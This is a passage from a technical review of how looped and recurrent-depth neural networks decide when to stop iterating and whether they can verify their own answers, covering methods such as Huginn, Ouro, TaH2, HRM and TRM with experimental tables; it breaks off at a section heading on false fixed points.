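Dehghani and colleagues found that halting each token separately with ACT lowered a Universal Transformer's average error on bAbI from 0.47 to 0.29 percent when the model was trained on all the tasks together. With a tenth of the training examples, it lowered the error from 8.50 to 7.78 percent and the number of failed tasks from eight to five. Later versions of the Universal Transformer often kept the repeated block but dropped the halting, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026).

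Huginn can stop iterating early without being trained to do so. Geiping and colleagues compare the next-token probabilities after two successive iterations and stop when their KL divergence falls below 0.0005. If there were only two possible tokens, a change in their probabilities from 70 and 30 percent to 72 and 28 percent would give a divergence of about 0.001, so the model would continue. It would stop if they changed only to 71 and 29 percent, which gives a divergence of about 0.00024.

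When a token stops early, it leaves no keys and values for the later iterations. Similar gaps ruined the predictions of the looped Mamba models in CHASE, but Huginn can work around them because the same weights produce the keys and values at every iteration. Later tokens can therefore use the last keys and values that each earlier token stored.

Huginn's rule takes little compute and has only one setting, but a prediction that has stopped changing may still be wrong. A small change at one iteration may also be followed by larger ones. For example, in a network that passes information across a maze one square at a time, the answer at a distant square may stay the same for many iterations until the information arrives.

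Ouro's exit gate predicts whether another pass will help. You, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, describe the last stage of its training. The developers freeze the rest of the model, run all the passes, and measure how much each pass lowers the loss. If I is the reduction, or zero if the loss rises, the gate's target for continuing is

σ(50(I − 0.005))

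A reduction of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90, a reduction of 0.005 gives 0.5, and no reduction gives 0.44. After each pass, the gate converts the state into a probability of stopping, and these probabilities combine as in PonderNet. In the tests by You and colleagues, a token stops when the total probability of having stopped reaches 0.5. If the gate gives 0.3 after the first pass and 0.5 after the second, the total is 0.3 and then 0.65, so the token stops after the second pass.

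Raschka points out that Ouro's released code runs all four passes before it selects an output. In that code, the gate changes which answer the model uses but saves no computation.

Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) uses a small network called a router, trained with the rest of the model, to decide how many times each token passes through the block. Raschka describes two versions. In one, the router selects which tokens to process at each repetition, and a token that is not selected gets no further passes. In the other, the router assigns each token one, two or three passes at the start. Because the router works from a token's state, the same word may get one pass in one sentence and three in another.

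In the first version of Mixture-of-Recursions, tokens compete for limited places, so a token's depth depends partly on how much computation the developer allows. The second version must predict each token's difficulty before the repeated block runs. At equal training compute, an ordinary transformer did better than Mixture-of-Recursions in the smallest models, which had 135 million parameters. Larger Mixture-of-Recursions models matched the ordinary transformer and often beat it, especially with small training budgets. Part of this advantage comes from using the computation saved by skipping passes to train on more text.

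### Looking more than one loop ahead

Huginn's rule evaluates only the last iteration, and Ouro's gate only the next. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RecurTrace*, trained a halting head to predict whether any later loop would help. They froze the weights of pretrained Qwen3 language models and repeated three of the middle layers. They also gave each token access to its own states from up to three earlier loops.

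To train the head, they measured the loss on the correct answer after each of 16 loops. If Lₜ is the loss after loop t, the head should continue when

the smallest loss after any later loop < Lₜ − 0.01

Suppose the losses after loops 1 to 4 are 1.20, 1.21, 0.90 and 0.95. A rule that checked only the next loop would stop after loop 1, because the loss is slightly higher after loop 2. The head is instead trained to continue after loops 1 and 2 and stop after loop 3. Computing these training targets requires the correct answer, but the trained head uses only the model's state. It chooses one number of loops for the whole prompt.

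Wang and colleagues compared halting rules on 2,400 mathematical word problems, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters that answers without writing out its reasoning:

| Rule | Average loops | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always one loop | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| Always two loops | 2.00 | 54.7% |
| Always eight loops | 8.00 | 53.6% |
| Always sixteen loops | 16.00 | 47.5% |
| ACT or PonderNet | 1.00 | 50.0% |
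| Stop when confident | 5.63 | 54.1% |
| RecurTrace, at least two loops | 2.04 | 56.9% |

The learned head does better than any fixed number of loops, although it stops 97.3 percent of the problems at the required minimum of two. The other 65 or so problems get more loops, which turn 56 wrong answers into right ones and 3 right answers into wrong ones. Without the minimum, the head stops most problems after one loop. When Wang and colleagues removed the minimum and lowered the stopping threshold, the model averaged 2.8 loops but got only 53.6 percent right, less than with a fixed two loops.

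The head is usually right when it continues, but it often stops too early. After two loops, further looping would have reduced the loss on about 153 problems. The head continued on about 55 of these, and on about ten where further looping would not have reduced the loss.

ACT and PonderNet stopped after one loop at every penalty strength tried, because few problems benefited enough from more loops to outweigh the penalty. Wang and colleagues rightly do not take this as refuting either method, because the rest of the model was frozen. Both methods were designed to train together with the network, so that it can learn to make later steps useful.

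### Which tokens benefit from another pass

You et al. asked whether looping is a good use of computation when a model can also write longer answers. They trained several versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same solutions to mathematics, programming and other problems. One was an ordinary transformer, one repeated all its layers, as Ouro does, and one repeated its middle layers, as Huginn does. These were new models built on the two designs, so the results do not directly describe the released Ouro and Huginn.

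For each token in a set of held-out solutions, they compared the loss after the first iteration with the loss after the last, and counted a difference of at most 0.001 as no change:

| Design | Tokens that gain | Stay the same | Get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro's, two passes | 26.0% | 52.3% | 21.7% |
| Huginn's, three iterations | 50.6% | 33.5% | 15.9% |

In the Ouro design, then, the second pass was wasted or harmful for about three quarters of the tokens.

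Next they tested the models on the AIME contests of 2024 to 2026, with 32 attempts per problem. They varied the computation by cutting off the answers at lengths from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the computation. The slope is the number of percentage points gained each time the computation per answer doubles:

| Model | Points per doubling of compute |
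|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.79 |
| Ouro's design, always two passes | 2.12 |
| Ouro's design with exit gate | 2.27 |
| Huginn's design, three iterations | 2.26 |
| TaH2 | 2.74 |

The Ouro and Huginn designs gain more accuracy per doubling of compute than the ordinary transformer, but they were less accurate at matched compute across the range where they could be compared. A model that starts 1.5 points behind and gains 0.33 points more per doubling needs about four and a half doublings, or 23 times the compute, to catch up.

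### How TaH2 allocates its passes

TaH2, the model that You and colleagues propose, starts from the same Qwen3 model but learns which tokens should get another pass. After each pass, a small network called the decider reads the token's original vector, its current state and the highest probabilities in the current prediction. The decider outputs a probability of continuing, and the token gets another pass if that probability is at least 0.5.

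During training, the model follows the decider's choices. If a token stops, the computer still runs one more pass on it, only to measure what that pass would have done to the loss. The decider's targets come from these measurements:

1. For each token still running, subtract the loss after the next pass from the current loss. A positive result is a gain.
2. Sort the gains from largest to smallest, and keep the largest until they make up 99 percent of the total.
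3. Label those tokens "continue" and all the others "stop".
4. Give a wrong decision more weight the further the token's gain is from the cutoff.

If four tokens have gains of 0.6, 0.3, 0.095 and 0.005, the first three make up 99.5 percent of the total, so the fourth should stop iterating. Leaving out such tiny gains helps, because they are mostly noise. Counting every positive gain lowered accuracy on the contests by 1.9 points, and weighting all decisions equally lowered it by 3.6 points.

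TaH2 trains the decider and the rest of the model together, so the model can adapt to the passes it will actually run. Ouro's procedure trains the model with every pass, and the model must then work with early exits. TaH2 also re-injects the token's original vector before each new pass. Its final prediction is a weighted average over the passes it ran, which brings back a feature of ACT.

With at most two passes per token, TaH2 averaged 40.6 percent over ten benchmarks, against 37.7 for the ordinary model, while doing 1.21 times as much arithmetic per token. A version that gave every token two passes scored 39.4 percent with 1.99 times the ordinary model's arithmetic. More than half of the improvement therefore came from TaH2's way of looping. The decider added the rest and removed most of the extra arithmetic.

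On the contests, the ordinary model levelled off at 12.0 percent, while TaH2 reached 15.4 percent with the same computation per answer. In larger models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, average scores on a somewhat different set of benchmarks rose by 3.2 and 2.4 points. These comparisons match computation only at inference. Training TaH2 took 1.87 times as much computation as training the ordinary model, and TaH2 took about a third longer to generate answers.

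Allowing more passes improved results further when the model was trained with them. With a maximum of eight passes, TaH2 averaged 42.5 percent on the ten benchmarks, using 2.37 times the ordinary model's arithmetic per token. Raising the eight-pass model's limit to twelve after training left its contest score at 16.2 percent, even though it used more passes on average. Lowering the limit to four reduced the score to 13.4 percent, below the 15.8 percent of a model trained with a limit of four. TaH2 can therefore use more computation on difficult tokens, but it shows no depth extrapolation.

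### What the rules measure

All these models can decide when to stop without what Gladstone and colleagues call verification, an estimate of how good the current answer is. The rules use other quantities:

| Rule | Quantity behind the decision |
|---|---|
| ACT | learned benefit of more updates, set against their cost |
| PonderNet | learned benefit, with a preference for a typical number of steps |
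| Huginn | change in the prediction during the last iteration |
| Ouro's gate | predicted benefit of the next pass |
| Mixture-of-Recursions | priority for a limited amount of computation |
| RecurTrace | predicted benefit of any later loop |
| TaH2 | predicted benefit of the next pass |

Some researchers have used signals more closely tied to correctness. In *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network to recognise objects in images and to predict how far an image had been rotated. The computer applies the rotations, so it can check the rotation predictions without human labels. They choose the number of iterations that gives the highest rotation accuracy, assuming that object-recognition accuracy rises and falls with rotation accuracy. However, their procedure picks one number for a whole set of test images and does not estimate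 whether the network has recognised a particular object.

Continuing after a wrong answer doesn't help if more computation won't correct it. Wang et al. also trained a head to continue whenever the current answer was wrong. It got 55.7 percent of the word problems right, compared with 56.9 percent for the head trained on predicted benefit. You et al. found a similar difference of 1.1 points when they trained TaH2's decider on whether the model's top prediction was wrong.

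A decision to stop does not mean that the answer is right. After two loops, the model of Wang and colleagues got 1,087 of the 2,400 word problems wrong, and it got only 151 of those right at any other number of loops up to 16. Even a perfect rule, which continued only when more loops would correct the answer, would stop on the other 936 and leave them wrong. None of the quantities in the table is the probability that the answer is right.

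## What counts as checking one's own answer

Verification means estimating how likely an answer is to be right. A verifier is a function that takes an input and a candidate answer and returns this estimate as a score. Some verifiers are exact, such as a program that checks a finished Sudoku against the rules. Others are trained networks, whose scores can be wrong.

### A path through a wall

Suppose a recurrent network has to draw a path through a maze, and the path it draws runs through a wall. A simple program can catch the mistake by following the path and looking up each square on the map. For a path of 20 squares, that takes 20 lookups. Meanwhile, four other quantities might suggest that the path is fine:

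| Quantity | What it measures | For the path through the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | whether further iterations change the answer | no change for 50 iterations |
| Probability | how strongly the output layer favours the answer | 0.99 for every square on the path |
| Stated confidence | the number a language model writes when asked how sure it is | 95 percent |
| Agreement | how often repeated runs give the same answer | ten times out of ten |

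None of these compares the path with the map. They can still be good evidence if right answers settle or recur more often than wrong ones, but researchers have to measure that for each model. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such a measurement on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles. The size of the last change to the grid separated right grids from wrong ones perfectly with one training method, but no better than chance with another.

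The value of agreement between runs depends on why the runs differ. A path-independent network reaches the same answer from any starting state, so it repeats a wrong answer as reliably as a right one. Answers vary more when a language model picks its words at random. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) sampled several answers per question from a version of Ouro. On logic questions, only 36 of the 1,855 answers that matched all the other samples for the same question were wrong.

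*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) points out a built-in weakness in using a model's probabilities to check its answer. A model that always picks the most likely token gives the answer its probabilities favour, so those probabilities cannot also show that a different answer would have been better, although a low probability can still be a warning sign.

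### No score for the answer

The second half of the claim by Gladstone and colleagues is that RNNs with recurrent depth have no mechanism for explicit verification. The argument has two premises:

1. Explicit verification requires a score for a candidate answer.
2. Models with recurrent depth output a prediction but no such score.

The first premise is a matter of definition, and the second is largely true. Huginn outputs next-token probabilities, and Ouro's exit gate predicts whether another pass will help. Next-token probabilities measure how likely a token is to come next, so a common mistake can receive a high probability. They still score every candidate token, and Gladstone and colleagues accept that language models can express uncertainty through them.

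*Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same gap in models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words. These models provide no score for choosing among several lines of reasoning, so the researchers trained an additional scoring head.

The claim is literally true, but these models may still contain information about whether their answers are right. Training only required Huginn's output layers to turn its state into a prediction, and the state may contain much that the output does not show.

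Gladstone and colleagues want models to learn verification because checking is often easier than solving, as with mazes. A network that has learned to solve small mazes may fail on large ones, but the rule against crossing walls is the same at any size. They also write that verification is exponentially easier than generation, but this is not true of every task. A search that visits each square at most once will find a path through any maze, so checking a given path saves only part of that work. A model checking who wrote a novel needs the same fact it would need to answer the question.

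### Reading Huginn's hidden states

Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, looked in Huginn's states for information about whether its answers were correct. Huginn starts from random noise, so two runs on the same problem can end in different answers. The researchers ran Huginn 100 times on each problem in SVAMP (short arithmetic word problems) and MBPP (small Python programming tasks). In each run they recorded the state after each of the 32 iterations, and they call this sequence of states a trajectory.

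In a three-dimensional projection, the trajectories that led to right answers lay close together, while those that led to wrong answers were scattered. The difference was small in the first few iterations and became clearer later.

They then trained a classifier to predict from a trajectory whether the answer is right:

1. Run Huginn five times on each training problem (50 times for MBPP, which has few problems) and mark every answer right or wrong.
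2. After each iteration, average the state over all the tokens of the answer. This gives 32 vectors per run.
3. Train a two-layer transformer to read the 32 vectors and predict the mark.

The measure of how well the verifier works is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect verifier gives 1.

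Du and colleagues also trained classifiers for ordinary language models, using the outputs of successive layers in place of successive iterations. The ROC-AUC on test problems was:

| Problems | Huginn | OLMo-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
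| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The information is clearly present, but it doesn't come from recurrent depth, since the ordinary models do about as well. *Silence the Judge* (2026) found a similar pattern in an ordinary language model, whose final hidden states clustered more tightly for right solutions than for wrong ones.

Huginn does not verify its own answers. The classifier that scores them is a second network, trained on answers that someone had already marked, and Huginn never receives the score. Based on the dimensions that Du and colleagues give, the classifier has about 600 million weights, a sixth as many as Huginn, so it is more than a simple readout and may compute things that Huginn does not.

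### Choosing among trajectories

The classifier can still make the whole system more accurate. The selection method runs Huginn 20 times on a problem, scores each trajectory, picks one at random and accepts it with probability

exp((r − r_max) / β)

Here r is the trajectory's score, r_max the highest score among the 20, and β a setting. If the method rejects the trajectory, it draws again. With β = 0.1 and a top score of 0.9, it always accepts the highest-scoring trajectory when it draws it. It has a 37 percent chance of accepting a drawn trajectory that scores 0.8 and a 2 percent chance of accepting one that scores 0.5. As β approaches zero, the method becomes best-of-N. The randomness is meant to limit the damage when the classifier gives its highest score to a wrong answer.

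The table shows the percentage of problems solved. GSM-Symbolic consists of altered GSM8K problems, and the third column comes from asking Huginn itself to evaluate the 20 answers:

| Problems | One run | Majority vote | Huginn's own evaluation | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 26.5 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 30.5 |
| SVAMP | 51.7 | 51.1 | 51.8 | 53.8 |
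| CommonsenseQA | 50.0 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 51.7 |
| MBPP | 27.8 | 28.8 | 22.6 | 29.9 |

The classifier helps on all five sets, and most on school mathematics. Du and colleagues also prove that using an imperfect classifier instead of a perfect one lowers accuracy by at most √(4ε/β), if its scores are never off by more than ε. But with ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that allows a loss of 63 percentage points, so the guarantee means little in practice.

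### Recognising right answers or easy questions

Although the classifier was almost perfect on SVAMP, the gain there was only about two points, because Huginn rarely gave both right and wrong answers to the same problem. Of the 1,000 test problems, it got 486 right in all 20 runs and 454 wrong in all 20. Only the other 60 had mixed results, so even a perfect verifier could not have raised accuracy above 54.6 percent. The classifier led to a right answer on about 53 of those 60 problems, compared with about 31 for a single run. It can therefore distinguish right from wrong answers to the same problem, at least on this small set.

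The same counts make the ROC-AUC of 0.99 less impressive. A score that depended only on whether Huginn always, sometimes or never solves a problem could not distinguish between two answers to the same problem. Yet it would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.998 if half the answers to the 60 problems Huginn sometimes solves were right.

Selection worked better with 16 iterations than with 32. At 16 iterations, 136 SVAMP problems had mixed answers. Accuracy after selection was 56.0 percent on SVAMP, compared with 53.9 at 32 iterations, and 43.4 percent on GSM8K, compared with 37.8. Du and colleagues suspect overthinking, but Huginn's training for path independence may be a simpler explanation, since it makes the answers, including the wrong ones, more alike as the model iterates.

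Kirin separated the two abilities more carefully in Ouro. The main test used logic questions, which ask whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules. A linear probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. The probe's ROC-AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for predictions based on the same tokens' probabilities.

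Much of that could come from the difficulty of the question. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the probe reached 0.683, while token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as the number of steps in the proof, reached 0.681.

Kirin therefore compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74 percent of 73 pairs, so it detects more than difficulty. However, a simple classifier given only the words of those 48 tokens scored 75 percent. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76 percent of the time when the wrong answer came sooner than the right one, but only 52 percent otherwise. It may mostly detect that the model is about to answer too early. On school mathematics, the probe was right in 53 percent of pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance.

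In another test, probes ranked finished answers from public datasets. A probe at an early layer picked one of the best answers 40 percent of the time after Ouro's first pass, 56 percent after the second and 63 percent after the third. Guessing would succeed 28 percent of the time. The extra passes made answer quality easier to read from Ouro's states, but the same probes did no better than chance in a small test on Ouro's own answers.

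Kirin found no sign that Ouro uses this information. Pushing the hidden states in the direction that the probe associates with right answers did not improve the answers. Giving more passes to the questions that a probe marked as hard worked no better than giving them to questions chosen at random.

### Asking a model whether it is right

A language model can also check an answer without any extra network if the user shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is correct. This fits the definition of a verifier, and any language model with recurrent depth can do it too. The check is a separate piece of text, whereas Gladstone and colleagues mean a check that is part of each prediction, but it may still help a user decide whether to trust the answer.

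Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 7,227 trivia questions. It answered 75.5 percent correctly. When asked to check its answers, it confirmed 98 percent of the right ones but also 68 percent of the wrong ones. By these figures, about 82 percent of its verdicts were correct. Approving every answer would have produced 75.5 percent correct verdicts, so the check added only a little information. A "no" was more informative than a "yes", since about 84 percent of the answers Gemma rejected were wrong. When Gemma could then revise its answers, its accuracy rose to 79.2 percent.

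Gemma's states also predicted its verdicts before the request to check appeared in its input. A probe on the states at the line break after the answer predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject, with a ROC-AUC of 0.958. The best prediction from its stated confidence and token probabilities reached 0.715.

Whether such a check is better than the answer's own probability depends on the task. In tests by Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, each model picked an answer to a multiple-choice question and then assigned a probability to the answer being true. The table compares the ROC-AUC of that probability with that of the average probability of the answer's tokens:

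| Model and questions | Average token probability | Self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, hard science exam questions | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen-7B, common misconceptions | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, common misconceptions | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, common misconceptions | 0.562 | 0.363 |

A value of 0.363 means that TinyLlama usually scored its wrong answers higher than its right ones. On the misconceptions, summing the tokens' log-probabilities instead of averaging them often separated right answers from wrong ones better than the self-check did, and it doesn't require running the model a second time.

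Models may also be worse at detecting a mistake while they are still working. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four models write down their confidence after every step of a mathematics solution. At the first wrong step, their average reported confidence was 95 to 99.9 percent. Confidence distinguished right from wrong steps at the same position with a ROC-AUC of only 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.50 is chance.

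The models did respond to doubt that came from someone else. Changing the number at the wrong step to 10 percent raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points compared with changing it to 95 percent. The same change at a correct step lowered the success rate by up to 22.8 points. All four models date from 2024, and newer reasoning models may notice more of their mistakes.

Running tests gives a model information it cannot get by thinking alone, but models that run tests still miss many errors. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. After producing a complete solution, the agents checked it in 99.5 percent of cases. When they reported an error, they were right 93 percent of the time. But they detected only 61 percent of the wrong solutions, and only 52 percent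 of the solutions that passed their checks were right. The last figure is low partly because most first solutions were wrong. The agents repaired about half of the errors they found.

A model seems especially lenient with its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was in general. The gap in knowledge that leads to a wrong answer could also prevent the model from recognising the mistake, though the study does not establish the cause.

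Training can make models better at judging their own solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to judge their own solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and with much shorter reasoning.

### Ouro and Huginn as judges

In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) asked Ouro to judge answers after one to eight passes. One set had 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and another had safe and unsafe replies to users. Ouro's judgments tended to become more accurate with more passes, even though its own answers usually get worse after the fourth pass.

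Linear probes on its hidden states slowly became less accurate over the same range. Kirin found that probe accuracy rose over the first three passes, but it used different answers and mostly earlier layers, so the two results are hard to compare.

However, a much larger model, Qwen3, wrote the mathematics answers. The experiment therefore shows that extra iterations can help Ouro judge another model's answers. The studies of ordinary models suggest that judging its own would be harder.

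Du and colleagues had Huginn evaluate its own answers, but only with 32 iterations. On GSM8K, using those evaluations to choose among 20 answers gave worse results than picking one at random. No published test seems to have varied the number of iterations while either model evaluated its own answers.

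## Small recursive puzzle solvers and false solutions

Unlike Huginn and Ouro, two much smaller models from 2025 that solve grid puzzles are trained to estimate whether their answers are right. They can also keep iterating long after they have filled in the grid, so researchers have used them to study whether an answer that has stopped changing is correct.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a network, HRM, with 27 million parameters and two hidden states. A fast module f_L updates the low-level state z_L, and a slow module f_H updates the high-level state z_H, from which an output layer reads the solution. Each module is a transformer with four layers. If x is the encoded puzzle, one cycle is

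z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), twice

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

After two cycles, which are the inner iterations, the model outputs a complete grid. The outer iteration runs this procedure up to 16 times, each time starting from the previous run's final states. All 16 runs together apply 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers.

The two speeds are meant to stop the network from settling too early. The fast state moves towards a fixed point that depends on the slow state, so whenever the slow state changes, the fast state has a new point to move towards.

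Training compares the grid with the correct solution after every outer step and immediately adjusts the weights. The next step starts from the current states without backpropagating into earlier steps, much like the progressive loss of Bansal and colleagues. Within a step, training backpropagates through only the last update of each module. This shortcut comes from deep equilibrium models and is strictly valid only at a fixed point.

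Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of these sets of puzzles:

- Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles. A good solver program has to undo 22 guesses per puzzle on average.
- Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes of 30 × 30 squares, and the model has to find the shortest path, which is always longer than 110 squares.
- ARC-AGI consists of tasks with two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

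### Which parts of the model matter

HRM solved about 40 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, a surprising score for such a small network. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tested it on hidden tasks. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) reports that HRM solved 32 percent of those and scored 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The two-speed design contributed little. When ARC Prize put an ordinary transformer of the same size into the same outer loop, it came within about five points of HRM. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) found that a single eight-layer module did as well on Sudoku as the two modules and took less than half the time. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) also found that a recurrent transformer with one state slightly outperformed HRM. Networks that did not iterate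 on the puzzle got more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong.

The outer loop matters much more. Allowing a second outer step in training raised the ARC-AGI-1 score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. Most of this benefit comes from using more steps in training. A model trained with up to 16 steps but run for only one at inference scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

Another reason ARC-AGI is a poor test of longer computation is that HRM has to learn each task's rule in training. When it solves a task, it receives an identification number instead of the task's example pairs. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that HRM's successor, which works the same way, solved nothing when given a blank or random number and reached most of its accuracy at the first step.

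Sudoku is a better test of depth extrapolation, the ability to improve by running for more steps than in training. An HRM trained with at most eight outer steps solved more Sudokus when it ran for 16. Looped language models mostly lack this ability.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced both modules with a single two-layer network, f. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) still has two states, but they are easier to interpret: y is the current answer and z is scratch work.

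z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

Only the first kind of update includes the puzzle in its input, which lets the network distinguish the two. The model takes up to 16 outer steps of three rounds each, for a maximum of 672 layer applications. Training backpropagates through the whole last round of each step, so it does not assume a fixed point.

The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved:

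| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 or 19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

The version without attention has a fixed weight for each pair of positions, which suits a small Sudoku grid but not a large maze.

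TRM scored 87.4 percent on Sudoku. Its score fell to 56.5 percent with HRM's gradient shortcut, to 71.9 percent when one state held both the answer and the scratch work, and to 79.5 percent with twice the layers and half the inner updates. The last drop was probably due to overfitting, because the larger network had only 1,000 puzzles to learn from. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried solving for a fixed point directly, which made training slower and results worse.

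### A head that predicts whether the answer is right

Both models have a halting head, a small linear layer that reads the answer state after each outer step. In HRM it outputs two numbers, one for stopping and one for continuing. The target for stopping is 1 if the whole grid is correct and 0 otherwise. The target for continuing is the larger of the two numbers after the next step, so the continuing number estimates the chance of stopping later on a correct grid. TRM keeps only the number for stopping and does just as well.

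If the head outputs a, its loss is −log a when the grid is right and −log(1 − a) when it is wrong. Suppose the head cannot tell a certain group of states apart, and 80 percent of them give right answers. Its average loss on the group is

−0.8 log a − 0.2 log(1 − a)

which is smallest at a = 0.8. Training therefore pushes the output towards the probability that the answer is right. Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet, by contrast, learn whether further steps are worth taking.

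This makes the head a simple verifier, but it can score only the model's own answers because its input is the model's state rather than the finished grid. HRM appeared in June 2025, a month before Gladstone and colleagues wrote that RNNs with recurrent depth lack explicit verification, so HRM was already a counterexample to their claim.

But in testing, both models originally ran all 16 outer steps without using the halting head. The head was there to save time in training by replacing a solved puzzle with a new one. With it, HRM spent an average of fewer than two outer steps on each Sudoku during training.

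A later design, *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), gives each cell v its own score q_v and combines the scores as

q = −log Σ exp(−q_v)

The result, q, stays close to the lowest cell score. If 80 cells score 6 and one scores −2, the average is 5.9 but q is about −2. The model stops only when q is above zero, so a single doubtful cell keeps it running.

### How accurate the heads are on new puzzles

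When Ge and colleagues let HRM's head stop the model on test Sudokus, accuracy did not improve, and running all the steps gave the best results. This is expected, because stopping early on a correct grid saves computation but cannot improve the answer. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) tested the head on compressed models that can finish a puzzle with a few extra steps at full precision. In every model that used the head to select which puzzles to finish this way, its selections were better than chance.

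The best evidence comes from choosing among several answers. TRM always gives the same answer to the same puzzle, so *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) adds random noise to the model's state at every outer step. It runs the model 100 times per puzzle, without retraining, and keeps the answer with the highest halting score.

On new logic puzzles from Pencil Puzzle Bench, a single run solved 80.0 percent. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 96.0 percent of the puzzles, and the head's choice was right for 94.6 percent, so the head captured about nine tenths of the possible gain over a single run. Choosing the most frequent answer solved only 86.2 percent, because the right answer was often rare. In a sample of 100 puzzles, the head's average output by the end was above 99 percent for right answers and below 1 percent for wrong ones.

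On Sudoku-Extreme, the same method raised accuracy from 87.3 to 98.75 percent, with a ceiling of 99.06. The head also beat voting on the task of placing queens on a 16 × 16 chessboard so that none attacks another. Its choice was valid for 75.5 percent of the boards, compared with 43.1 percent for the most frequent answer. Many of those boards have several valid solutions, which split the vote, while wrong answers are often identical.

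The head did much worse on mazes. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 95.7 percent of mazes, but the head picked a right answer for only 84.5 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for a single run without noise. Voting reached 87.0 percent. Part of the problem is that the benchmark accepts only one path per maze, even if others are equally short. When Sghaier and colleagues accepted any shortest path, the head's choice was right for 91.3 percent of mazes and the vote for 93.2 percent. The head was trained on the single-path labels, so it may have learned to reject some valid paths.

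Strong noise also made the head's choices less accurate on Sudoku. At the highest noise level, their accuracy fell from 98.5 to 80.0 percent, while the accuracy of voting fell by less than four points. Such noise probably produces states unlike any in training, and picking the highest of many scores favours states that the head scores too highly.

Zhao and Tang (2026), in *Energy-guided Recursive Model*, compared the head with a score computed from the rules of each puzzle. They took 128 answers per puzzle from a related model, EqR, and let each method choose among them:

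| Puzzles | One run | Most frequent answer | Halting head | Rules | Any answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 89.3 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Pencil puzzles | 68.4 | 79.1 | 83.4 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Mazes | 89.1 | 97.8 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

The rules found a correct answer whenever there was one. The head came close on Sudoku but fell almost five points short on the pencil puzzles, a mixed set in which each type has its own rules.

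The states also contain more detailed information than the head outputs. By the last step, linear probes could predict with about 90 percent accuracy which cells of HRM's Sudoku grid were wrong and where the grid broke a rule, though this is easier because most cells are right by then. When Rodrigues and Kang removed the directions the probes used, HRM's results changed no more than when they removed random ones, so there is no sign that the model uses this information to correct itself.

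### False fixed points

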